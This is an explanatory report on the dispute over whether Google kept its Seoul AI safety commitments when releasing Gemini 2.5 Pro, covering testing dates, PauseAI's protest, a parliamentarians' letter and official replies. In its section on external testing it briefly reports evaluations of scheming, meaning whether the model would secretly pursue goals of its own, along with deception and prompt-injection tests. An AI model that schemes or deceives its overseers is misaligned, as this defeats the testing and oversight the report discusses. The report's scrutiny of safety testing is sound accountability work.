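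Google's exception for exceptional jumps also weakens the argument. Google knew by 25 March that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a large advance, because it had announced that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". In June it wrote that it had run its full set of tests "because Gemini 2.5 Pro showed marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. Such improvements are a reason to doubt forecasts based on the older model. Google could reply that a marked improvement is not an exceptional one, since it has not published a definition of either, but it evidently thought the difference was large enough to require new tests.

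Google had also changed its tests. The older hacking challenges could not measure how much a model helps human attackers, so a forecast about Cyber Uplift Level 1 needed results from the new ones. Google's charts include Gemini 2.0's scores on the new challenges, though five are missing for the Pro model. The company did not say whether it had these scores before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had also improved its deception tests so much since evaluating Gemini 2.0 that it considered the old and new results impossible to compare.

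Nobody outside Google could have checked the forecast in March, because it depended on Gemini 2.0 test results that were not public when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) cites Thomas Woodside's observation that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced in February 2024.

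Google made the argument more cautiously in its June report. It wrote that later models were "unlikely" to reach a CCL, whereas in May it had written that it could "assume" they would not. Google also added that it tests when it anticipates exceptional progress, as well as when it sees such progress, and removed the sentence about the confidence it had drawn from Gemini 2.0.

Even the "full suite" of tests did not cover the finished model completely. Google's conclusion that no CCL had been reached covers the 17 June version, but the report's deception results come from the March version. For deception, Google therefore assumes that the model had not changed much since March.

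### Whether the tests came before the release

No document gives a date for the dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closest is the first model card, where Google wrote that "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities were held prior to release". The list below that sentence includes the FSF evaluations. On a plain reading, Google ran at least some of them before the model came out.

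It is unclear which release the sentence refers to. The card's title is "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", and the preview began ten days after the experimental version, so tests in the last week of March would have come after the experimental release but before the preview. Google also did not say that it had finished every kind of test on the list.

By 9 May Google had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the FSF evaluations from the list to a separate, present-tense sentence about testing that "we perform". This may have been routine editing, because the card now covered two versions with different release dates, but it removed the only wording that had placed the tests before a release.

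Google's statement to Fortune on 2 April does not settle the matter, because the spokesperson mentioned only development and assurance evaluations, not the FSF. In the June report Google put assurance evaluations and FSF evaluations under one heading, so the spokesperson may have meant both. However, the report describes the standard assurance evaluations as tests of content rules, unfair bias and similar matters. Google said it gave these results to the council that reviews releases, but did not say the same of the FSF results.

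At least some of the published scores probably come from later testing. In the 9 May update, Google replaced its deception results for the March version with results from new versions of the tests. It may still have run such tests earlier.

Google's documents don't date the dangerous-capability tests, so two accounts are possible. Google may have completed the tests before 25 March and taken a month to write them up, or it may have released the model based on the Gemini 2.0 results and finished testing afterwards. Kevin Bankston raised the second possibility in April, when the first card came out without results. The argument about Gemini 2.0 makes it more plausible, because a company with complete results for the new model would have had little need to cite confidence based on the old one. But this is only an inference, and the first card's phrase "prior to release" supports the first account.

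### Outside testing in the June report

According to both PauseAI and TIME, Google first publicly mentioned outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the expanded card of 28 April. In the 9 May version, Google wrote that it tests for weapons risks both internally and through "third party external testers", and that it was reporting only the internal results. Google did not run its own in-depth expert assessment of chemical weapons risks and referred to the outside testers' work on chemistry, so the card included no findings from such an assessment.

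Section 5.8 of the technical report, about two and a half pages long, covers external testing. Google said it had worked with and paid "a small set of independent external groups", including civil society and commercial organisations. The groups used the model through Google AI Studio for "a number of weeks" and, like other users of the site, could switch off its safety filters. They had no access to the model's inner workings. As with Gemini 1.5, they used their own methods, and they gave Google their raw data as well as their findings. Google's specialists then rated the severity of the findings and noted whether any crossed a CCL.

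The section also summarises some of the findings:

- **Scheming.** One group tested whether the model would secretly pursue goals of its own. It found the model about as capable of this as others it had tested, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
- **Cyberattacks.** Testers found the model capable, with a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Specialists playing the part of attackers got detailed and often accurate information, but the steps were too general to enable an attack.
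- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** The answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail someone would need to act on them.

These findings broadly agree with Google's own. The section also describes tests on two other topics but gives no results for them. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The other is harm to society, where testers examined radicalisation and threats to democracy. Google had no matching internal tests for these social harms, so it had only the outside results. It wrote that it had passed them to the relevant teams.

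Google did not name the groups or say how many there were. It did not publish their reports or its severity ratings, or say whether their work had led it to change the model or delay a release. In the version of the section dated 17 June, Google did not mention a government among the testers. It has used the phrase "a government body" about its outside testers elsewhere, and if that phrase is in the technical report now, Google probably added it in a later revision.

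The section also lacks dates, but it identifies the version the groups tested as Preview 05-06. Google released this version to the public on 6 May. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that it was coming out a couple of weeks early so that developers could have it sooner. The technical report came six weeks after the release, so all the outside testing could have taken place after the model was public. Google may have given the groups access earlier, but it did not say so.

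Google described no outside tests of the version it had released on 25 March, which people had already been using for six weeks. The 28 April card's mention of outside testers might refer to such tests, or only to Google's general practice. Google wrote that it had focused the outside groups' work on an early version "to capture early findings", and that they had not tested the version that went into general availability. By June, the public knew that outsiders had examined one intermediate version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and roughly what they had found. Google did not identify any of them until August, when TIME asked about the parliamentarians' letter.

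## The protest outside Google DeepMind, June 2025

On Monday 30 June, thirteen days after Google published its technical report, PauseAI supporters met in King's Cross Square at about 5.30pm. Ella Hughes, the group's organising director, said in a speech that AI companies were less regulated than sandwich shops, Business Insider reported. The protesters then marched to DeepMind's office on Handyside Street, where they chanted as staff left work and held a mock trial of Google, with a judge and jury. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a real court could not have heard the case.

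The protest came at the end of a training weekend for PauseAI volunteers in Shoreditch, east London. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) advertised sessions on community building, social media and digital organising, with accommodation for up to 50 people. The speakers included Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, explained such pairings of conference and protest a year later in *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026). People sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest, he wrote, and the organisers can then ask them to register for both.

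### How many people came

PauseAI had predicted more than 100 protesters, and Foot repeated the figure in the Islington Tribune three days before the event. At one point PauseAI's online invitation showed 100 people as "going". Business Insider put the crowd at about 60. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a much larger London march in 2026, described the 2025 protest as "just a few dozen people".

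Business Insider's figure is the best available because it comes from a news outlet reporting on the day. It is also close to the number of volunteers at the training weekend, which Miller put at around 60. The two groups probably overlapped heavily, so the protest may have drawn few people from outside PauseAI's existing membership. One protester, Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress on AI, had flown in from Philadelphia.

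PauseAI called the event its "biggest protest yet". This is plausible, because Miller says PauseAI UK's largest previous protest drew fewer than 50 people. In a September newsletter, *A new phase for PauseAI*, PauseAI called it "the largest AI safety protest ever". That is harder to check, because it depends on which AI protests count as safety protests.

PauseAI does not seem to have held another London protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Miller's account of the group's year lists a letter, a book launch party, a film screening and a parliamentary debate after June, but no second protest. The list is incomplete, since it also omits the June protest. But at the 2026 march, Miller told Transformer that the march had grown out of "a tiny protest eight months ago", which matches the June date. Two men went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in September 2025, but they wanted an end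 to the race to build human-level AI, and PauseAI said it was not behind their action.

### The three demands

PauseAI called on Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" in line with common understanding, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. Say plainly which public bodies and outside organisations test each new model, and exactly when they do so.

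PauseAI's demands go beyond the text of the Seoul commitments, although the group presented them as a modest request that Google honour promises it had already made. The commitments leave deployment undefined and set no deadline for reports on individual models. They require companies to explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment, but not to give the dates of each test. PauseAI was asking Google to fill these gaps in the way most useful to the public.

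A definition of deployment based on public access would have stopped Google from using the "experimental" label as a reason to wait. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as deployed on 25 March, or at the latest on 29 March, when Google opened it to free users of the Gemini app, and any assessment required before deployment would have been due by then. But the definition would not have required Google to publish anything on that date, because the promise to assess risks before deployment is separate from the promises about transparency.

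PauseAI demanded a timeline for publishing the reports but did not specify how long Google should be allowed, so Google could have met the demand by announcing that its reports would come out three months after each release. Even so, a fixed date would have given critics something definite to hold the company to. In April Google had promised only that a report was "forthcoming".

The most important question that the technical report left open was whether anyone outside Google had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public began using it. Naming the testers and giving the dates of their tests would have settled it. Google might not have been free to do this without the testers' agreement, since UK AISI had declined in 2024 to say whose models it had tested. But Google could at least have said whether a government had taken part.

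None of the demands would have required Google to use outside testers, delay a release or stop work on a model. Google could have met all three by stating, on a published schedule, that it had tested its model without outside testers.

### Why a group that wants a moratorium asked for so little

PauseAI acknowledged that its request fell short of its larger aim, writing on the protest page that what it needed right now was "basic accountability". It argued from precedent. Voluntary pledges carry no legal penalty, so a company that breaks one risks only its reputation. If a leading developer's reputation doesn't suffer, its competitors learn that they can do the same, so PauseAI wanted to contest a breach while the stakes were still fairly low.

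PauseAI's argument depends on Google having broken a promise, which was in dispute, but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro being dangerous. Google was not the first company to release a major model or tool before its safety report. OpenAI had done so with Deep Research in February, so the precedent that worried PauseAI already existed by the time of the protest. That made it more urgent to object, but it also meant that a change of practice at Google alone would not have been enough.

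PauseAI also argued, on more technical grounds, for testing "each generation" of models because AI might leap forward suddenly and catch people off guard. Google's case for testing at intervals depends on such leaps not happening. If they do happen, the results for a new model matter most in its first days of public use, and Google published none for Gemini 2.5 Pro in that period.

PauseAI also gave a political reason in its timeline of the affair, arguing that holding Google to account would protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make it easier to pass future AI regulation. The summits had produced few concrete results beyond promises such as these, and would count for less if companies could ignore them. But a successful campaign to enforce voluntary pledges could also make regulation less likely by persuading ministers that they did not need a law. PauseAI evidently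 judged that publicizing the breach would help the case for legislation more than getting Google to keep its promise would hurt it.

Miller later wrote that PauseAI supports some policies short of a pause because they make AI safer directly and because they can increase the group's influence and credibility. Miller's example was the August letter to DeepMind, which repeated the complaint behind the protest and, in Miller's view, helped establish PauseAI's voice in British AI policy. Miller also warned that campaigners have strong short-term reasons to water down their demands, and was glad that the group's name committed it to demanding a pause.

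### PauseAI corrects its account of the pledge

PauseAI changed its description of what Google had promised, apparently before the protest. In its original invitation, the group described outside testing before release as a firm duty. The amended invitation, which still refers to the protest as a future event, has softer wording that also appears on the group's later web page.

| Subject | Original invitation | Amended invitation |
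|---|---|---|
| What Google pledged in Seoul | To test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release" | To test its models rigorously, and to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" |
| The White House and Hiroshima pledges | Google appears to have violated them, along with the Seoul commitments | Google appears to have violated them "at least in spirit" |
| What PauseAI wanted | Proper external testing before release, and transparent reports on the results | Timely and transparent reports on pre-deployment safety testing |
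| The three demands | Not included | Included |

The amended wording is much closer to paragraph I, as AGORA's copy of the commitments shows. The commitments' actual wording left Google room to argue that no outside testing was appropriate. If Google had promised independent testing before every release, releasing a model without it would have been a plain breach.

The correction therefore shifted the focus of PauseAI's case from testing to disclosure. Its strongest charge became that Google had not explained whether governments were involved, even after Fortune asked. On paragraph I, PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the pledge, because its first safety report came out almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing. Even this claim is open to challenge, since a late report does not prove that the assessment was late. PauseAI's demand changed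 for the same reason, as it could hardly ask Google to "honour" a promise of outside testing that Google had not made.

PauseAI seems to have had the correct text of the pledge while a mistaken account of it was circulating. The first version of its timeline, written before the protest, quoted paragraph I with the words "as appropriate". Yet the first version of the protest page drafted for its website (PauseAI, 2025) combined the three demands with the mistaken account. The page also dated the protest 30 July in its first line and 30 June in its last, which suggests haste more than an attempt to mislead.

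The mistake still meant that readers of Foot's preview in the Islington Tribune got the stronger accusation, which Google could have rebutted by pointing to the text. PauseAI had particular reason to quote the commitments accurately because it was accusing Google of breaking them. It also overstated its case in both versions of the invitation by writing that Google "refused" to answer Fortune's question about governments. In its timeline, it wrote more cautiously that Google did not answer.

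### What the protesters told the press

The demands concerned definitions, dates and names, but the protesters who spoke to the Islington Tribune mostly talked about extinction and jobs (Loubser, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*). Bergman said AI would "kill you and your kids" unless people secured regulation soon, and wanted AI companies to face the same rules as a meat packer or a hairdresser. Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, said it was "incredibly likely" that everyone would die if anyone built AI that people could not control.

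Hughes said AI was already taking jobs and would affect professionals as well as call centre and supermarket staff. Hughes cited studies from Germany in which law graduates struggled to find jobs because firms were using AI for entry-level work.

These fears explain why people joined the protest, and they fit PauseAI's wider aims. Miller says the group presents the different risks of AI as a single spectrum, with job losses as a "stepping stone" towards concern about extinction. But the fears have little to do with whether Google published a model card on time, and some of what the protesters said went well beyond PauseAI's accusation. Bergman complained that companies release AI "with no one looking at it at all". By then Google had published its own test results and a summary of findings from outside groups. PauseAI's complaint was that this information had come late and without the testers'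 names.

Loubser's article spent only a few lines on the narrow charge and did not name Gemini 2.5 Pro. Foot's preview mentioned only "a recently released language model". Local readers would have learned that campaigners feared AI and thought Google had broken a promise, but not which model was at issue or what Google had failed to publish.

Business Insider gave more attention to the dispute over safety testing but wrongly dated the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to April, when only the paid preview began. The error favours Google because it implies that the first model card came at most about two weeks after the release, rather than 22 days.

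### The response from ministers and DeepMind

Hughes told Loubser that the protest was a reminder that people were paying attention, "even if the politicians are letting things slide". At least one MP had already raised the matter. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that on 24 June, six days before the protest, the MP asked whether the technology secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that UK AISI was in ongoing talks with all the major developers, including Google DeepMind, about how they were implementing their safety frameworks.

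A second question, tabled the day Clark replied, was about the government's assessment of Google's compliance specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's answer of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, began with the same two sentences.

DeepMind did not respond to Business Insider. It gave the Islington Tribune a short statement, which Foot printed before the protest and Loubser printed again after it. A spokesperson said the company was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society" and would keep providing information to support responsible use of its models. The statement did not mention Seoul, Gemini 2.5 Pro or any of the three demands.

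The spokesperson came closest to addressing the complaint by saying that DeepMind continued "to evolve our model testing and reporting" in response to rapid changes in the technology. This resembles the clause in the Seoul commitments that allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", but the clause also requires companies to explain the changes, which DeepMind's statement did not do.

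## The letter from UK parliamentarians, August 2025

After the protest, PauseAI took its complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's legislatures. Volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK wrote the letter, sent it under its own name and London address, and showed it to TIME before publication. TIME first reported the story on 29 August 2025, and Fortune covered it the same day.

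PauseAI UK had few people to do this work. In 2026 Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 would reliably take part when asked. Emailing an MP takes little effort, and MPs expect to hear from constituents. But about a third of the signatories sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents, so PauseAI presumably approached many of them in some other way.

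### Who signed

TIME and Fortune both reported 60 signatories. In its September newsletter, PauseAI reported that another MP had signed that week. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 names, so two more people appear to have signed later. PauseAI also counts four civil society organisations among the letter's supporters.

| Legislature | Signatories | Members in 2025 | Share |
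|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 | 650 | 2% |
| House of Lords | 22 (20 peers, 2 bishops) | More than 800 | Under 3% |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 129 | 8% |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 | 60 | 12% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | 90 | 11% |

The signatories came from more than ten parties, as PauseAI said. They include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat, Green, Plaid Cymru and Scottish National Party politicians. The ten from Northern Ireland belong to five other parties, from the Democratic Unionists on the right to People Before Profit on the socialist left.

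Support in the Commons was much narrower. Fourteen MPs signed, including all four Greens and all four from Plaid Cymru. Only three belonged to Labour, the governing party, which had about 400 seats. Two were Conservatives and one was an independent. No Liberal Democrat MP signed, although several of the party's peers did. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, did not sign either. The 27 signatories in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could raise the matter locally, but a law binding AI developers across the UK would have to pass at Westminster. The letter showed that concern about Google's conduct crossed party lines, but the government had no reason to fear a rebellion over it.

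Some of the signatories had relevant experience. Lord Browne of Ladyton is a former Labour defence secretary. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and digital rights campaigner, had spent much of that year pressing the government to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they used. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, sat on a Lords committee that reported on AI in 2018. George Freeman, a Conservative MP, was science minister until November 2023. The Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Baroness Featherstone and the Bishop of Leeds took part in a Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind Gemini.

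### The case against Google

The signatories mainly accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII" of the Seoul commitments. They listed three things they said Google had "explicitly committed" to. The table compares these with the original wording in AGORA's copy.

| Paragraph | In the letter | In the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| I | Safety tests "before deploying" models, with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate | Companies will assess risks before deploying a model, and "should also consider" outside results "as appropriate" |
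| VII | "Public transparency" into testing processes | "Public transparency" on how companies carry out paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| VIII | Disclosing "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved | Explaining "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing a company's models, its safety framework and its adherence to that framework |

The quoted words are all genuine, and PauseAI kept the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "if at all", which weaken the promises. Its first invitation to the June protest, by contrast, had described outside testing as a firm duty. But PauseAI overstated the commitments in its own words around the quotations. It called the use of outside evaluators an explicit commitment, which treats a "should" as a promise, and it left out the exceptions to paragraph VII. "Disclosing" also suggests telling the public,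 while the original "explain" does not specify who receives the explanation.

The evidence only partly supported the charge under paragraph VIII. The signatories complained that no safety report had accompanied the release, but paragraph VIII covers the role of outsiders and does not require a report. The complaint had a better basis in the opening of the Seoul text, where companies promise to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do, and a better one still in the White House pledge, but the signatories cited neither. As evidence on outsiders, they said Google had "refused" to tell journalists whether UK AISI took part, although Fortune had reported only that Google did not answer.

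The letter also did not cover anything Google published after April, including the June technical report. The signatories wrote that Google had published only a "minimal" model card, a month after the release. The first card was minimal, but Google published it after 22 days, and the version it published after about a month was much fuller.

PauseAI did mention the later reports in the briefing that accompanied the letter, and pointed out that none of them named the outside testers or said whether a government had been involved. This was a stronger argument than the letter's, because more than four months had passed since Fortune put the question to Google.

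The signatories responded to the "experimental" label by arguing that a model "has been deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to anyone within four days of its release. Google defined the stages of a release by their purpose. Tulsee Doshi had told TIME in April that an experimental release was a limited one, meant to gather feedback and improve the model before its production launch, when a model card would follow. Public access is the better measure for a promise to assess risks before deployment, because people can misuse a model, or be harmed by it, as soon as they can use it.

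The signatories then reminded Hassabis that he had said artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can match people at any mental task, might arrive within five years. They added that leading researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. PauseAI's briefing cites a May 2025 Axios report for the first claim and the 2023 survey of AI researchers for the second, but it gives no source for Hinton's or Bengio's own estimates.

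The letter uses Hassabis's forecast and the extinction estimates to explain why a late document should matter to politicians. The forecast was the more effective of the two, because Google could hardly dismiss its own AI chief's expectations as alarmism. Neither claim affects whether Google broke a promise in March, so someone who thought the extinction estimates far too high could still accept the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

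Finally, the signatories were troubled that Google, which had helped set the Seoul standards, would be "among the first to abandon them", and asked how anyone could then expect other companies to take the standards seriously. This argument would have applied equally to OpenAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments and had released Deep Research without a safety report about seven weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro. Miller told TIME that PauseAI was also concerned about other apparent violations, but had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby in London.

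The letter ended with the three demands from the June protest, almost unchanged: a definition of deployment based on public access, a timeline for safety reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their work. The signatories set no deadline for a reply and asked nothing of the government, although many of them could vote on legislation.

### What the signatories said

PauseAI published short statements from six of the signatories. The politicians kept to the narrow complaint that a powerful company had made a promise and the public could not tell whether the company had kept it. None of them mentioned extinction or AGI, whereas people at the June protest had talked to the local press mainly about extinction and lost jobs.

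Kidron's statement was the closest to the letter's demands. She argued that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, meaning that people know when testing took place and who carried it out. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said the public had a right to know how companies test such powerful systems. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru objected to leaving AI safety to Silicon Valley, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, wanted Google to "come clean" about its testing. Browne was the only one of the six to describe the wider danger of a race to deploy ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards.

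Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME that companies should test new technology themselves and not involve the public in experiments. He compared Google to a car maker that releases a vehicle and asks drivers for feedback when they crash, hit pedestrians or find that the brakes don't work. He was answering Doshi, who had described experimental releases as a way of collecting feedback. But Doshi had also said that Google had already run safety tests on the model, so the comparison is unfair if those tests were thorough. A closer parallel would be a car maker that says it has checked the brakes but will publish the results later. Most people would not accept that either, and car makers, unlike AI developers, need official approval before they can sell a new model.

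Croft doubted that anything had prevented Google from publishing a report on the day of release, and saw the delay as a question of priorities. He asked how much of Google's AI investment went to public safety and reassurance, and how much to computing power.

### Labour's promise to regulate

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister whose Conservative government negotiated the Seoul commitments, said in the UK government's announcement that they would "ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability". Labour promised to go further in its 2024 election manifesto, with binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. During the campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME.

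The new government still held to this plan at the start of 2025. In a written answer on 15 January (UK Parliament, 2025), a minister said the binding requirements would build on the voluntary commitments from Seoul and Bletchley and put UK AISI on a permanent footing. A law based on the Seoul text would have had to settle points the text leaves vague, including when a model counts as deployed and when a company must report on it. PauseAI was asking Google to settle the same points voluntarily.

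According to TIME, reports emerged in February that the government had delayed its plans in order to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the UK the next month, the government had promised to make companies share their safety tests but had not yet introduced a bill.

Ministers did not use the Seoul commitments to put public pressure on Google either. When an MP asked in July for an assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Feryal Clark gave none. In her answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, she welcomed Google's recent framework for dealing with deceptive AI and its plans to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). A third question that summer was about what the government was doing to ensure that all the Seoul signatories kept their commitments. Clark gave the same general reply as before,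 as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows.

Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation", a conclusion that was not in the letter.

### Parliament after the letter

Kyle left the technology department in September, and Liz Kendall replaced him. In October an MP asked about the effect of making developers test advanced models before release. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that UK AISI tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament.

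PauseAI had more success in securing a debate. It proposed and helped to organise one on AI safety, held on 10 December in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs do not vote on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had signed the letter, opened it and thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). He complained that a sandwich faced more regulation than AI companies, much as PauseAI's Ella Hughes had said at the June protest. He also pointed out that UK AISI depended on companies' goodwill. Lake, the other signatory who spoke, wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists agreed it could be done safely.

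Miller later wrote that "several" of the MPs who signed the letter spoke in the debate, but the record lists only Mohamed and Lake. Miller believes that both used PauseAI's notes, as did Shockat Adam, an MP who had not signed. Only two MPs and one peer, by Miller's count, had attended PauseAI UK's October screening in Parliament of a documentary about a proposed Californian AI law. Signing a letter takes far less time than attending an event, so the 63 names are a poor guide to how many politicians would work for the cause.

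No one in the December debate mentioned the letter, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Seoul commitments by name. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed the letter, came closest when she said she did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. She asked whether a bill would require safety evaluations before release and transparency from companies. Narayan replied that the government did not speculate on legislation, and gave no date for a bill.

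In January 2026 Narayan also declined to tell an MP whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, the kind of information that the letter had sought from Google. He said that, because of commercial and security sensitivities, the government gave no "running commentary" on which models the institute could test (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Unless the institute published its results, the public would have to rely on the companies to say whether it had tested a model. In September 2026 the House of Commons science committee was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were sufficient.

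## DeepMind's reply and the dispute over whether it broke a commitment, August and September 2025

DeepMind responded to the letter through the press on the day PauseAI published it. A spokesperson told TIME by email that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson wrote that DeepMind's models undergo rigorous safety checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune received the same statement that Friday, with an added line defending the company's testing and reporting as transparent.

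DeepMind had not previously told the press that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did not answer when Fortune asked in April. But it again offered no argument about what the commitments required. It did not explain when it considers a model deployed or how soon after a release it owes the public a report, although two of the letter's three demands were about those questions. Its statement was also in the present tense, so it could be true in August even if DeepMind had not been fulfilling its commitments in the spring, the period the accusation covered.

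DeepMind does not appear to have replied to PauseAI directly, and UK AISI does not appear to have commented at all. The institute's silence is consistent with the government's later refusal to say which models it could test. In August, the public therefore learned about the institute's role only from DeepMind, mostly through TIME.

### When UK AISI received the model

TIME's most important finding came from DeepMind, which told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Someone who read only the official statement, which referred to the development process, would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before the public could use it. Google opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people by TIME's count, within four days of the release.

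DeepMind did not give an exact date, so the institute may have received the model a few days or several months after the release. If it had the model before 17 June, DeepMind could say that government testing came before general availability, the stage at which Google treats a model as finished. PauseAI counts a model as deployed once the public can use it, so by its definition any access after 25 March came too late.

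The government said in a statement recorded by Parallel Parliament that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, including some of DeepMind's, and that its findings had led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". The institute could not have prompted such changes to the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released in March. It could have influenced the May and June versions, but neither Google nor the institute has said whether it did.

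DeepMind also told TIME that it had shared the model with a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; the security company Dreadnode; and Vaultis. Given its speciality, Apollo may be the unnamed group whose scheming tests appear in Google's June technical report, but Google has not said which group ran which tests.

In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), a post on DeepMind's website, listed the same three among the outside experts who test the company's models. According to the post, DeepMind had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. That relationship was 16 months old by March 2025, so it is hard to blame the late access on a lack of contacts or working arrangements.

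TIME did not report when Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis received the model. According to the June technical report, Google's outside groups tested the version released on 6 May. Nothing Google has published shows that anyone outside the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March. It is reasonable to suspect that nobody did, because DeepMind would have had good reason to mention any earlier outside tests in its August reply. But it gave timing only for UK AISI, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

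### How the press covered the reply

TIME had the letter before publication and questioned DeepMind about the testers' names and the timing. It also pointed out a conflict in Google's earlier explanation. Tulsee Doshi had described experimental releases as limited, days after Google gave the model to every user of the Gemini app.

Fortune mostly repeated the letter's charges and DeepMind's statement, adding background from its earlier reporting on the White House and Hiroshima pledges and on other developers. It did not mention that UK AISI received the model after the release. Its readers could easily have concluded that DeepMind had given a good answer to the question Fortune asked in April.

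MLex published *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* on 1 September 2025. MLex sells regulatory news to companies and their lawyers, so the dispute had reached people who advise on compliance. The article's short summary covers the accusation and the demands but not DeepMind's denial.

The August articles also contain several factual errors.

| Article | Claim | Correct account |
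|---|---|---|
| TIME and Fortune | The Seoul summit took place in February 2024 | It took place in May 2024 |
| TIME | OpenAI reported on Deep Research after 22 days | It took 23 days |
| Fortune | Google first released the model as a "preview" | It first released it as "experimental"; the preview began ten days later |
| Fortune | Google said in May that a technical report would follow | It had already said so in April |
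| Fortune | The longer report came months after the full version | Both came out on 17 June |

The wrong date for the summit does not affect the argument, since Google released the model long after either month. But it suggests that Fortune took its account of the summit from TIME. The two articles describe the event in almost the same words, and Nolan and Kahn had given the correct month in Fortune in April. The two outlets' agreement in August therefore adds little evidence against Google.

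Fortune's last error is more unfair to the company, which published the technical report when it had promised to. The long wait was between the first public release and the report.

### Whether Google assessed the risks before deployment

The Seoul commitments did not include the promise that Viscount Colville of Culross described in the House of Lords on 21 July. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, Colville, a crossbench peer who later signed the letter, said that Google and other companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit, six months before Seoul, not to release frontier models "without a safety card explaining how they had been tested and by whom". Google would have had little defence if it had made that promise.

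At Bletchley, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, would work together to test new models before release. If Google did agree to give UK AISI its models before release, then sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro afterwards broke that agreement more plainly than it broke anything in the Seoul text. But the details of the agreement never became public, and it may never have had precise terms. PauseAI did not base its case on the Bletchley agreement.

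Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Colville that UK AISI was bringing in companies' models, finding their vulnerabilities and helping the companies build in safety. He did not mention Google. DeepMind's disclosure to TIME five weeks later showed that this work on the model Colville had asked about began only after the public had access to it.

In paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, the companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. There is some evidence that Google did. Its spokesperson told Fortune a week after the release that the company had already tested the model internally, and Google wrote in the first model card that it had run evaluations "prior to release". An assessment can also draw on an older model's results, and Google had concluded from its Gemini 2.0 results that the next generation would probably not reach a dangerous level.

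Google could also argue that it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro only at general availability, by which time it had published its test results. Few people would use "deployed" that way, because Google was already selling the model to businesses and offering it free to everyone with the app. The companies also wrote in paragraph I that they would consider "foreseeable use and misuse", both of which begin when people get access.

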